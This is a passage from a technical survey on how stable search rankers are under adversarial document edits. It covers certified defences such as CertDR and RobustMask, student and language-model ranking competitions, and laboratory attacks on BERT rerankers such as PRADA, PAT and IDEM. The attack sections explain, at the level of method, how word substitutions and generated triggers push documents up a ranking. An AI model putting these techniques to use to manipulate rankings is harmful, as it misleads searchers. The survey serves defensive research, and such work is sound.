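so *K* is ‖*w*‖. With weights 3 and 4, an edit of length 0.2 can change the score by at most 1.0. The edit (0.12, 0.16) reaches this limit, while (0.16, −0.12), which is just as long, changes nothing.

If both authors edit their pages, with edits *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, the gap between the two scores changes by at most ‖*w*‖·‖*v*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>‖, so identical edits don't change the order. The discount in KT-rel comes from this inequality and also depends on the difference between the two edits.

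Training usually includes regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. RankSVM minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum\max\bigl(0,\;1-w\cdot(d^+-d^-)\bigr)$$

over *n* training pairs in which *d*<sup>+</sup> is more relevant than *d*<sup>−</sup>. The sum penalises every pair in which the better document isn't at least one point ahead. A larger λ makes ‖*w*‖ smaller, so each edit has less power over the score. Goren and colleagues conclude that, all else being equal, stronger regularisation makes swaps less likely.

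The condition "all else being equal" matters because smaller weights help only if the gaps between scores shrink less than the weights do. Halving every weight halves ‖*w*‖, but it also halves every gap, so exactly the same edits swap the same pairs. RankSVM's training tends to keep the gaps from shrinking as much, because it aims for a one-point lead whatever the size of the weights. Swapping a pair that is one point apart takes an edit longer than 0.2 when ‖*w*‖ is 5, and longer than 0.5 when ‖*w*‖ is 2. But strong regularisation also lets more pairs fall short of the one-point lead, so the corollary describes a tendency, and ‖*w*‖ alone isn't enough to determine which of two models is more robust.

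Stronger regularisation also reduces a model's variance, which is how much the learned ranker would change with a different training sample. This led Goren and colleagues to their variance conjecture, that learned ranking functions with lower variance produce more robust rankings. They have not proved it, but their tests on pages from the student competition agree with it for both RankSVM and LambdaMART. The algebra above doesn't extend to LambdaMART, because a tiny edit can push a feature past a threshold and make the score jump, so no *K* covers all edits.

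Low variance doesn't guarantee robustness. BM25 with fixed constants learns nothing from training examples, so its scores don't vary with the training set, yet keyword stuffing raises them. A robust ranker can also be useless. If a model gave every document the same score, edits would never change its ranking. Goren and colleagues leave the effect of edits on relevance to later work.

### From score gaps to a limit on Kendall's tau

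Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, describes a swap as the moment when the gap between two scores crosses zero, and the Kendall distance as the count of such swaps. A limit on score changes therefore gives a limit on KT. Suppose a ranker scores each document alone, and an edit can move the target document's score by at most ε. The target can then swap only with documents whose scores lie within ε of its own. Since an edit moves the score either up or down, only the documents on one side count. If *a* documents above the target and *b* documents below it lie within ε, then

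$$\mathrm{KT}\le\frac{2\max(a,b)}{n(n-1)}$$

In this example, the five wine-stain pages have invented scores, and ε is 1.0, the most that an edit of length 0.2 can change a page's score under the ranker with weights 3 and 4.

| Target | Score | Within reach above | Within reach below | KT at most | τ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | – | B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 7.4 | A | C, D | 0.2 | 0.6 |
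| C | 6.9 | B | D | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| D | 6.6 | B, C | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| E | 3.0 | – | – | 0 | 1 |

Without the scores, we would know only that editing one page in a list of five keeps KT at or below 0.4. From the scores, we also know that E can't move at all and that the spray company can't lift C to first place, because that would take more than 1.1 points.

If all five authors edit their pages, two scores can move towards each other, so every pair with a gap of up to 2ε is at risk of changing order. *MCIR* (2026) uses this argument to bound the share of discordant pairs when estimation errors disturb a ranking of a model's input features. Here, six of the ten pairs lie within 2.0 points, which allows a KT of up to 0.6 and a τ as low as −0.2. The ranking would reach both limits if A fell to 7.0 and B to 7.2 while C rose to 7.4 and D to 7.6.

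The limit depends on the spacing of the candidates as well as the ranker. If the five pages were three points apart, the same edit against the same ranker could not change the order. A test set with many near-equal candidates will therefore make a ranker look fragile.

Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, propose a measure that allows for "dense regions", or groups of near-equal items. The user chooses a number of places *k* and a range of reasonable changes to one item's numerical attributes. Local stability is the share of that range in which changes are too small to move the item more than *k* places. In their example of invented universities, the top one would fall to third place with four fewer publications in computer systems, but to fourth only with 17 fewer, because the top three form a dense region. The measure works with any ranker because it needs only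 the ranker's output. Computing it exactly is intractable, so Campbell and Moskovitch estimate it by sampling, with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

These results all concern changes to numeric features, but someone who edits a page changes words. One added sentence may shift a feature such as the BM25 score a little or a lot, so a guarantee against text edits has to be stated in terms of the number of words changed.

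### Averaging over altered copies

A BERT-type ranker has no short list of weights that would give ε directly. Checking every possible edit is also infeasible, because a 58-word passage with two synonyms for each word has 3<sup>58</sup> versions. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the ranker with a smoothed one, which randomly alters a document many times, scores each altered copy with the original model, and averages the scores. If an attacker's edit hardly changes which copies can be produced, it can't change the average much, however the original model scores individual copies.

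Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, made the first attempt to apply the idea to text rankers. Their method, CertDR, creates copies by replacing each word at random with a word from its set of near-synonyms. The attacker may replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a table that the defender knows. For each word, let *o<sub>w</sub>* be the smallest share of its replacement set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. The smoothed score of document *d*, which lies between 0 and 1, can then rise by at most

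$$o_d=1-\prod_{w\in d}o_w$$

If every word in a 58-word passage has an overlap of 0.99, the limit is 0.44. Wu and colleagues can construct a ranker that reaches this limit, so no smaller limit is possible without knowing more about the original ranker.

Wu and colleagues call a ranked list certified top-*K* robust if no permitted edit can bring a document from below place *K* into the top *K*. This is certain when the smoothed score at place *K* exceeds the score at place *K* + 1 by more than the largest *o<sub>d</sub>* among the lower documents. The reasoning is the same as in the table of five pages, with *o<sub>d</sub>* in place of ε. In practice, they estimate the averages from 1,000 altered copies and allow for sampling error, so each certificate holds with at least 95% probability.

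They tested 200 queries on each of two collections from MS MARCO, a large set of real questions from Microsoft's search engine Bing. One contains web documents of about 1,129 words, the other passages of about 58 words. These are the percentages of queries that received a certificate:

| *K* | BM25, documents | BERT, documents | BM25, passages | BERT, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
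| 4 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Even at best, fewer than one query in six received a certificate. The share for BERT on passages doubled between *K* = 4 and *K* = 5, because the fifth passage often has a score close to the fourth while the sixth is further behind. A query without a certificate may still resist edits, because certification requires the score gap to exceed a limit that allows for the worst possible ranker.

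Wu and colleagues also ran PRADA, a word-substitution attack, and counted it as successful if the target document rose at all. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases against the undefended BERT ranker on web documents, and in 40.0% against CertDR. But the CertDR figure includes only certified queries, and at the cutoff they used, *K* = 10, only six of the 200 queries (3.0%) were certified. The guarantee is also limited, because a valid certificate should keep attacked documents from entering the top ten, but they can still rise in the ranks below it, as 40.0% did.

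### Masking words instead of replacing them

CertDR's main weakness is that real attackers don't tell the defender which synonyms they will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed this assumption for text classifiers, which assign a text to a category. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy, classifies all the copies, and takes a majority vote. If a copy hides all the edited words, it is identical to a copy of the original text. Only copies in which at least one edited word remains visible can change their vote. For a text of *T* words with *k* words left visible and *R* edited words, the share of copies affected is

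$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

In a passage of 58 words this gives:

| Words hidden | Words visible | Copies affected by 1 edited word | Copies affected by 3 edited words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 71% | 98% |
| 60% | 23 | 40% | 79% |
| 90% | 6 | 10% | 28% |

Zeng and colleagues could guarantee that the classification of more than half of the texts in a set of news articles would stay the same if any five words in a text were changed. In a set of film reviews, they could guarantee the same for any two words. These guarantees hold whether the attacker uses a synonym, a misspelling or an unrelated word.

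Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to rankers in *RobustMask*. They fine-tuned a BERT-type model to judge which of two passages is more relevant when some of the words are masked. BERT suits this task because it was originally trained partly to guess hidden words. At search time the system scores many masked copies of each candidate and ranks the candidates by their average scores. To certify a list, it finds the largest *R* for which the gap between the average scores at places *K* and *K* + 1 exceeds the possible gain from *R* edited words.

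Liu and colleagues report RobustMask certificates for 58% of queries at *K* = 10, against 9.5% for CertDR. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a CertDR certificate covers synonym substitutions for every word, while a RobustMask certificate covers any replacement but only for a limited number of words, which varies by query. Liu and colleagues also report that more than 20% of candidates in the top ten are safe against any change to up to 30% of their words.

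A more serious problem is that the theorem behind these figures counts the same probability twice. RanMASK limits the change in a vote share to β·Δ, where β is the share of the affected copies that originally voted for the winning category. RobustMask's printed limit on the gain in score is α·β·Δ, where α is the probability of drawing a particular set of visible words, or one divided by the number of possible sets. The proof has already used α in taking the average when it multiplies by it again. A 58-word passage with six visible words has about 40 million possible sets, so the extra factor makes the limit about 40 million times smaller.

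A two-word document with one word visible at a time is a counterexample to the theorem as printed. Suppose both copies, each showing one word, score 0, and the attacker replaces one word with a word that scores 1 whenever it is visible. The average score rises from 0 to 1/2. But α is 1/2, β is 1 and Δ is 1/2, so the theorem's upper bound on the rise is only 1/4.

Removing α doesn't fully repair the guarantee. For a ranker, β is the average score of the affected copies after the edit, and the defender can't know that edit in advance. Liu and colleagues estimate β by sampling and treat it as roughly equal to the smoothed score. A skilled attacker, however, would look for words that score far above average. The safe choice is β = 1, which Levine and Feizi used in the earlier work on images that the masking idea comes from. Editing 17 of 58 words, about 30%, affects 89% of the copies even when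 the ranker hides 90% of the words. With β = 1, a certificate would then require a gap of 0.89 between neighbouring documents on a scale from 0 to 1, and few neighbours are likely to be that far apart.

With α included, the test would pass for almost any query and any number of edited words. The reported certificates cover fewer cases than that, so the experiments probably used a different rule from the printed one. The percentages can't be treated as guarantees until they are recalculated with a valid limit.

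The attack experiments don't depend on the theorem. They used the 2019 web queries, and the attacks changed at most 5% of each passage, or about three words in 58. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the top ten. The original heading labels them defence success rates, but the discussion treats them as successes for the attacker.

| BERT ranker | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
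|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| 30% hidden | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| 60% hidden | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| 90% hidden | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

Semantic collision and PAT add a short generated text that the ranker wrongly scores as relevant. Masking reduced the success of all four attacks, in most cases by more than half once the ranker masked 60% of the words. With BGE, a model that compares numerical representations of query and passage, masking 90% reduced every attack's success rate to 0%. But Liu and colleagues report how masking affects unattacked rankings only for the BERT ranker, so BGE may have become hard to attack because masking made it insensitive to the text.

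### What a top-*K* certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only the boundary between the top *K* documents and the rest. It doesn't rule out reordering within the top *K*, such as a rise from tenth place to first, or movements further down the list. Wu and colleagues leave the order within the top *K* to future work.

For this reason a certificate and Kendall's tau can disagree about which attack was worse. Take a list of 100 documents and *K* = 10. If an edit moves a document from place 100 to place 11, the certificate still holds, although τ falls to 0.964. A move from place 11 to place 10 violates the certificate but lowers τ only to 0.9996. The closest agreement is between a certificate with *K* = 1 and top change (TC), because if no other document can reach first place, TC is 0 unless the edit is to the top document.

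When the ranker scores each document alone, the certificate covers edits to all the documents below place *K* at once, because each of them stays below the unchanged document at that place. It doesn't hold if someone also lowers the score of a top-*K* document by editing it, and it doesn't apply to a listwise language model, which doesn't score documents separately.

The certificates also have a gap for inserted text. RobustMask counts edits position by position, so both texts must have the same length. Liu and colleagues handled attacks that add text by inserting it at the beginning and cutting the same number of words from the end, but this shifts every remaining word. "Red wine on the carpet" becomes "Stain red wine on the", and all five positions differ. An attack that adds 5% new words can therefore exceed the certified limit many times over, and the good results against keyword stuffing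 are experimental, with no guarantee. For text classifiers, *CERT-ED* (2024) provides certificates for edit distance, which counts inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones, but neither CertDR nor RobustMask offers this for rankers.

Both methods also start from a fixed list of candidates, so they don't cover a new document that enters through the first search. Some defences for question-answering systems allow for added documents, but they protect the answer rather than the ranking. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), one such defence, RobustRAG, guarantees accurate responses when an attacker adds a limited number of malicious documents.

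### The cost of a guarantee

Smoothing changes the ranking even when nobody attacks. Wu and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), which gives a query 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and 0 if the top ten contain none. For BERT on web documents, smoothing lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.226. Training the model on altered texts raised it to 0.364.

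Masking does much less damage to ranking quality. On MS MARCO passages, Liu and colleagues measured an MRR@10 of 0.343 for their ranker without smoothing, 0.340 with 30% of the words hidden, and 0.341 with 60% hidden, compared with 0.319 for CertDR. On the 2019 queries, nDCG@10 rose slightly, from 0.712 without smoothing to 0.717 with 30% hidden and 0.715 with 60% hidden, while CertDR lowered it to 0.661.

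Stronger guarantees need more masking, which can reduce accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results for RanMASK on news classification. With 40% of the words masked, accuracy was 96.2%, and the guarantee for a typical text covered one changed word. With 90% masked, accuracy fell to 91.1%, and the guarantee covered five changed words.

A smoothed ranker needs far more computation than an ordinary one because it orders candidates by averages over many copies of each. With 1,000 copies each, as in CertDR's estimates, ranking 100 candidates would take 100,000 model runs instead of 100. Liu and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 copies and found little difference in MRR@10. Those settings would take between 5,000 and 20,000 runs. They consider this acceptable for a small model when the copies can run in parallel, but they compared masking rates only on the 2019 queries because testing on all 6,980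 MS MARCO queries would have taken too long.

Certification requires additional model runs. In an image-classification example from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), each image takes 2,000 runs, with 50 used to determine the label and 1,950 used for the certificate. The paper proposes a substitute test that needs only one run for the certificate, but its guarantee limits how often certification fails across many inputs and no longer covers each input individually.

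## Competitions in which authors edit documents to win

Authors competing for a place in the results can read the page that beat them and rewrite their own, so their edits are more predictable than the full range a certificate covers. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied this behaviour by running a writing competition among students. They published the texts as a dataset, the Adversarial Search Collection (ASRC). Two later studies, from 2018 and 2021, use it to compare how stable different rankers are when authors compete.

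### Eight rounds for a better grade

Fifty-two students on an information retrieval course took part. Each wrote for three of the 31 commercially oriented queries. Five students competed for each query, except for one query with six. They began with an example of a relevant text and submitted a plain text of at most 150 words in each of eight rounds. From the second round on, they could see the previous ranking and their rivals' texts. Students whose texts ranked high earned bonus points towards their course grade.

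The ranker was a LambdaMART model that used features of the text, such as the share of query words it contained. The students knew neither the model nor its features. The organisers also demoted keyword-stuffed texts, copies of a rival's text, and texts that stayed close to the original example. This last rule pushed authors to move away from a text known to be relevant, which few real publishers would want to do.

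The students submitted 1,248 texts, of which 897 were unique, so authors often kept a text for another round. Only two students never won a match, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24. The top author changed for 6 to 26 of the 31 queries, depending on the round, giving an average TC of 0.19 to 0.84.

Winners rarely changed their texts, while losers made theirs more like the winning text. Raifer and colleagues followed texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. Some started with a higher share of query words than the winner and others with a lower one, but both groups converged on the winner's level. The same happened with other features, although the student authors didn't know the ranker used them.

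To explain this, the paper models the competition as a repeated game. Competing authors assume that the score rises with some feature up to an ideal value and falls beyond it. Suppose a text with 20% query words loses to one with 50%. The ideal value must be above 20%, because otherwise the score would fall from 20% to 50% and the first text would have won. The losing author therefore has nothing to gain from using fewer query words, but may gain by moving towards 50%. The winning author has no reason to change the text, since every edit carries a small penalty. Raifer and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium in which all authors minimise their regret, meaning the gap between their result and the best they could have achieved had they known the ranker.

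Authors imitated previous winners consistently enough that results could be predicted without access to the ranker. In rounds where the top author changed, a classifier that used only word changes and similarity to the previous winner correctly labelled 87.8% of the texts as winners or losers. Predicting that every text would lose was correct for 75.3% of them.

### Replaying the rounds on other rankers

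Goren and colleagues used the students' texts to test rankers that had played no part in the competition. For each query, they used a ranker to order the texts from round 1 and then the texts that the same authors submitted in round 2. They treated an author's two texts as one document and compared the two lists. They repeated this for every pair of successive rounds, so each score averages 217 comparisons (31 queries times seven pairs of rounds). Every round consists of texts written to win, so none of the lists is an unmanipulated baseline.

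The competition had produced too few texts for training, so they trained RankSVM and LambdaMART on a large web collection. They chose the settings for ranking quality, but only from ranges that also gave stable rankings. They replaced the organisers' penalties with a ranking feature based on how many human assessors had marked a text as spam or keyword-stuffed.

| Measure | Unchanged order | Unrelated orders, on average | RankSVM | LambdaMART |
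|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT | 0 | 0.50 | 0.264 | 0.343 |
| TC | 0 | 0.80 | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| RBO (*p* = 0.7) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.703 | 0.613 |

The values for unchanged and unrelated orders apply to lists of five. The RBO values are calculated as if the lists agreed completely below fifth place. Stopping the sum at fifth place would lower them to 0.83 for unchanged orders and 0.39 for unrelated ones.

RankSVM was more stable than LambdaMART on all three measures, and the differences are statistically significant. About 26% of pairs flipped under RankSVM (τ = 0.47) and 34% under LambdaMART (τ = 0.31). The top author changed in 87 of the 217 comparisons under RankSVM and in 130 under LambdaMART.

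LambdaMART still scored higher than RankSVM on KT-rel, which gives less weight to a swap when the two texts changed in different ways or by different amounts. LambdaMART's score was 1.399 and RankSVM's was 1.008, which makes LambdaMART's 39% higher, compared with 30% on plain KT. Both rankers received the same edits, so the wider gap suggests that slightly more of LambdaMART's swaps were between texts whose edits differed little.

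### Regularisation and stability

The algebra for linear rankers suggests that stronger regularisation makes swaps less likely. To test this, Goren and colleagues trained 189 RankSVM models with different regularisation settings and 30 LambdaMART models ranging from 150 trees with 5 leaves each to 440 trees with 150 leaves each. They correlated the models' robustness scores with the length of the weight vector, ‖*w*‖, for RankSVM and with the number of trees and leaves for LambdaMART. Higher values of these measures mean weaker regularisation.

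| Models | Coefficient | KT | RBO | TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankSVM, 71 models with ‖*w*‖ below 15 | Pearson | 0.889 | −0.841 | 0.567 |
| RankSVM, all models | Pearson | 0.806 | −0.780 | 0.503 |
| RankSVM, all models | Spearman | 0.330 | −0.466 | 0.284 |
| RankSVM, all models | Kendall | 0.246 | −0.343 | 0.217 |
| LambdaMART, 30 models | Pearson | 0.674 | −0.615 | 0.525 |
| LambdaMART, 30 models | Spearman | 0.725 | −0.600 | 0.506 |
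| LambdaMART, 30 models | Kendall | 0.549 | −0.453 | 0.366 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. Kendall's tau is used both in the KT column, which contains distances between lists of documents, and in the rows labelled "Kendall", which compare the order of models by regularisation with their order by robustness score.

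Every coefficient has the expected sign, including the negative ones for RBO, where a higher value means a more stable ranking. For RankSVM, the strength of the relationship depends on which models are included. Goren and colleagues based their main analysis on the 71 models because their sampling had produced a cluster with ‖*w*‖ just above 15. When they include the others, the Spearman correlation with KT is only 0.33. The results are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. For LambdaMART, trees and leaves increased together, so their effects can't be separated.

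TC has the weakest Pearson correlation for both kinds of ranker. This is unsurprising because TC reduces each comparison to a yes or no, whereas KT uses all ten pairs.

### Eleven rankers in 2021

Wu and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to eleven rankers. Two of them, BM25 and query likelihood, match words. Query likelihood estimates the probability of the query given the words in the text. Three others, RankSVM, LambdaMART and Prank, use engineered features. Prank is a linear model that learns from one document at a time. The other six are neural and include BERT and ColBERT, a faster variant of BERT that encodes the query and the document separately.

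Wu and colleagues also measured each ranker's accuracy with mean average precision (MAP). For each relevant document, MAP takes the share of documents ranked at or above it that are relevant, and averages these shares, first over the query's relevant documents and then over all queries. The table gives each ranker's place for stability and for accuracy, where 1 is best.

| Ranker | Type | Stability (TC) | Relevance (MAP) |
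|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 1 | 2= |
| Query likelihood | Word matching | 2 | 2= |
| DRMM | Earlier neural model | 3 | 11 |
| RankSVM | Features | 4 | 1 |
| ColBERT | BERT-type | 5 | 9 |
| Conv-KNRM | Earlier neural model | 6 | 10 |
| BERT | BERT-type | 7= | 7 |
| Duet | Earlier neural model | 7= | 8 |
| DSSM | Earlier neural model | 9 | 5 |
| Prank | Features | 10 | 4 |
| LambdaMART | Features | 11 | 6 |

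BM25 and query likelihood also had the lowest KT. As in the 2018 study, RankSVM was more stable than LambdaMART. The variance conjecture, that rankers are more stable if they vary less with their training data, fits only part of this order. Prank is linear and should have low variance, yet it came tenth, behind six neural networks with far more parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning from single documents, rather than from pairs, made Prank more vulnerable.

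These results are now mainly of historical interest. BERT and ColBERT were the newest of the eleven models tested, and none was a large language model prompted to rank documents. All eleven score each document separately, so the study doesn't cover rankers that read candidates together.

### A ranker that ignores the text

Wu and colleagues attribute the stability of the word-matching models to low sensitivity to differences between relevant documents. Such stability isn't obviously a virtue, since a program that sorted the texts by student number would score perfectly on KT, TC and RBO. Stability scores therefore need to be reported together with relevance scores.

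DRMM had the third-best stability but the worst relevance. Across the eleven rankers, stability and relevance were almost unrelated. Of the 55 pairs of rankers, the more stable ranker had the higher MAP in 26 and the lower MAP in 27, and the other two pairs were tied on one of the criteria.

Relevance scores on ASRC can hardly show whether a ranker ignores the text. Assessors judged 1,113 of the 1,279 texts (87%) relevant. If four texts in a list of five are relevant, a random order has an expected average precision of 0.86, and if all five are relevant, any order scores 1. At the overall rate of 87%, random orders would give a MAP of roughly 0.87 to 0.91, depending on how the irrelevant texts are spread over the lists. Goren and colleagues measured 0.846 for RankSVM and 0.825 for LambdaMART. Sorting by student number would have given perfect stability. It would probably also have given a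 higher MAP than either ranker, unless Goren and colleagues used a stricter definition of relevance for MAP than the one behind the count of 1,113.

Their results on the web collection are a better check because it has many more irrelevant pages. There, RankSVM's MAP rose until ‖*w*‖ reached about 5 and then fell, so very strong regularisation made the rankings less relevant. On ASRC, MAP fell as ‖*w*‖ grew (Pearson correlation −0.918), so someone who chose a model from the ASRC results alone could easily regularise it too much.

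Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* that edits made to raise a document's rank can harm retrieval even when the resulting document is of high quality. They propose relevance estimates that account for document authors' incentives.

### Deserved changes and borrowed edits

KT suits this design better than it suits an attack on a single document. Judging by the number of repeated texts, three or four of the five authors changed their text in a typical step. KT can reach 0.9 when three of the five texts are edited, and the ranking can reverse completely when four are, so the ceiling on KT hardly matters.

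KT and its discounted versions also count deserved changes, such as the rise of a text after its author replaced a vague paragraph with a clear answer. Because ASRC includes relevance judgements, researchers could count only the swaps that put a less relevant text above a more relevant one, which would come closer to measuring harm to the searcher.

A second difficulty is that the students wrote for one particular ranker, a LambdaMART model with extra penalties. When Wu and colleagues replayed the edits on BM25 or BERT, they tested how those models react to texts written for a different ranker. Goren and colleagues defend the replay by arguing that the students wrote only to rank high and that the original ranker was strong. This makes the edits realistic, but not equally dangerous to every model. LambdaMART was the less stable ranker in 2018 and the least stable in 2021, perhaps partly because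 it most resembled the ranker the students wrote for.

A later experiment shows how much the target ranker can matter. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to rewrite texts for a particular ranker and entered it in games against four other language-model authors. It would have finished first in 20% of rounds by chance.

| Ranker used in training | Ranker used in the games | Rounds won |
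|---|---|---|
| E5 | E5 | 60% |
| E5 | Contriever | 28% |
| E5 | BM25 | 29% |
| Contriever | E5 | 50% |
| Contriever | BM25 | 58% |

E5 and Contriever both compare numerical representations of the query and the text, but skills learned on E5 carried over poorly to the other rankers, while skills learned on Contriever carried over well. The author could also see the new ranker's past results during the games, an advantage that is missing when a text is simply replayed. A fair comparison of two rankers would therefore need a separate competition under each.

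The short lists also affect KT. Swapping two neighbouring texts changes KT by 0.1 in a list of five but by only 0.0002 in a list of 100, so a KT of 0.343 from ASRC can't be compared directly with a value from a reranking experiment.

Imitation may also make rankings less stable as a competition goes on. When losers copy the winner, the texts become more alike and their scores probably move closer together, so a smaller edit can swap their ranks. An average KT over all rounds reflects both this effect and the ranker's own sensitivity to edits.

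### Language models as authors

In some later competitions, authors competed under the ranker being studied. For *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) recruited 84 students and added bots that wrote with GPT-3.5. They ran four competitions of ten rounds each. Each competition used either LambdaMART or BERT as the ranker and either allowed or forbade AI writing tools. Each document competed for three queries on the same topic.

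The study used RBO to compare the rankings for the three queries within a round. With this design, comparing rankings from successive rounds could have provided the fair comparison that ASRC lacks, but the study did not use RBO that way. At least 65% of the texts that won any query under LambdaMART won all three, compared with fewer than 9% under BERT. BERT was thus much more sensitive to the wording of the query, which is a different property from sensitivity to edits. On sensitivity to edits, Nachimovsky and colleagues cite evidence from Vasilisky and colleagues that BERT reacts strongly to document changes in single-query competitions.

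They also prove that a competition over several queries may never settle. Suppose two authors compete for three queries, and a text scores best on a query when more than half of it is devoted to that query. Whatever one author writes, the other can win two of the three queries by giving each slightly more space. The loser then has a reason to rewrite, so the ranking can keep changing even if the ranker is working as intended.

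Other studies measure how far a language model can raise a text's rank. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o rewrite one student's text at a time and ranked the result against the texts the other students submitted in the next round. Their main measure, scaled promotion, divides the rise in rank by the largest rise possible, so a move from fourth to second place scores 2/3. In round 7 of ASRC, their two best prompts scored 0.345 and 0.315. In an earlier competition with E5 as the ranker, they scored 0.241 and 0.341.

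Bardas and colleagues then entered the same two prompts in live games against students, again with E5. Promotion fell to 0.098 and 0.050, although the bots still did better than the students. Part of the drop may be due to opponents who could respond, which is impossible when texts are replayed. The live games also used different queries and more players, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The study also reports the texts' quality, relevance and faithfulness to the originals, but not the stability of the whole list.

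In *RLRF*, too, the main results are win rates and faithfulness. These depend on the opponents as well as the ranker. The author that won 60% of rounds on E5 had trained on simulated competitions, while a version trained only on which rewrites E5 ranked higher won 29% against the same kinds of opponents. The difference comes from the author's training, so a win rate can't serve as a robustness score for the ranker.

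Researchers can repeat a competition under many conditions by simulating the authors. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) built a simulator and used it to generate 22 datasets. Each contains 30 games of 30 rounds, with four or five language models as authors. The models all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't represent the strongest available. The rankers were E5, Contriever and BM25.

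The human benchmark comes from *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025), part of a wider study of rankers that also reward variety among the results. In each of its 15 games, four students competed for seven rounds with E5 as the ranker. The language models imitated winners even more than the students did and wrote less varied texts. Wins were also spread more evenly among the language models. The best author in a game won about 35% of rounds, compared with about 65% among students. This share doesn't determine TC, because an author can win the same number of rounds consecutively or scattered through the game.

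In the simulator, the choice of language model and prompt affected the similarity of the texts far more than the choice of ranker did. This result describes the authors' behaviour. The three rankers may still have differed in stability, because rankers can reorder similar texts by different amounts.

Mordo and colleagues report similarity, variety, quality, relevance and shares of wins, but not KT, TC or RBO between rounds. Since the simulator saves every text and ranking, other researchers could calculate those three missing scores from the published datasets, but they would first have to decide how to treat copies. In games between authors based on Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the texts in each list were unique by the end. A ranker that scores each text alone gives identical texts the same score, so KT for those rounds would partly depend on how ties are broken.

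## Laboratory attacks on neural rerankers

In a writing competition, several texts change between one ranking and the next. Laboratory attacks usually change one document and keep the rest of the list fixed, so researchers can attribute its new place to a single edit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, set out the procedure that most of these studies follow:

1. Take a query and its candidate list, usually 100 or 1,000 documents, and let the victim model (the ranker under attack) put them in order.
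2. Pick a target document from low in the list.
3. Edit it within a limit, such as 20 replaced words or one added sentence.
4. Swap the edited version for the original, rank again, and record how far the document moved.

Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT ranker using 200 queries from each of the two MS MARCO collections. For each query, they targeted nine documents, one from each block of ten ranks between 11 and 100. Later studies mostly use the MS MARCO passages.

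### The attacks of 2022 to 2024

PRADA tries to raise a target document's rank by replacing some of its words with near-synonyms. The attacker sees only the victim model's rankings, so they train a copy of the model and use it to calculate which words matter most to the document's score. They also use the copy to calculate how those words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) would have to shift to raise the score. For each important word, PRADA picks the near-synonym closest to the shifted embedding, tries it on the victim model, and keeps it only if the document's rank improves.

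PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the target web documents by changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of the target passages by changing 7.8%. Most of the success seems to come from the trial and error at the end, since PRADA still raised 94.7% of the web documents when it used random shifts instead of calculated ones. When Wu and colleagues dropped the synonym list and the tests on the victim model, and used the word nearest the shifted embedding, the rate fell to 39.6%.

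*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) presents PAT, an attack that puts a six-word phrase, called a trigger, in front of a passage and leaves the passage itself unchanged. A copy of the model under attack guides the choice of each word, while a language model keeps the phrase fluent and another model checks that it fits the passage. The paper tested PAT on the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries. Against MiniLM, a small BERT-type reranker, 92.2% of these passages rose, by 373 places on average, and 15.2% reached the top 100. The checks on fluency and fit weaken the attack. Without them, the average rise was 557 places, and putting the query itself in front of the passage gave an average rise of 945.

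IDEM, the attack introduced in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), adds a whole sentence to the document. It uses the language model BART to generate up to 500 sentences that link the query to the document, each at most 12 words long. A copy of the victim model scores the relevance of each sentence at every possible position, a second model scores its coherence there, and the attack uses the sentence and position with the best combined score. A rough imitation of the victim is enough because the copy only chooses among finished sentences.

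EMPRA (2024) also adds sentences, but finds each one by starting from the document's content and shifting a sentence's embedding step by step towards the query (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, *Led to Mislead*, 2026). The resulting sentence keeps some connection to the document while scoring well for the query.

### A single word

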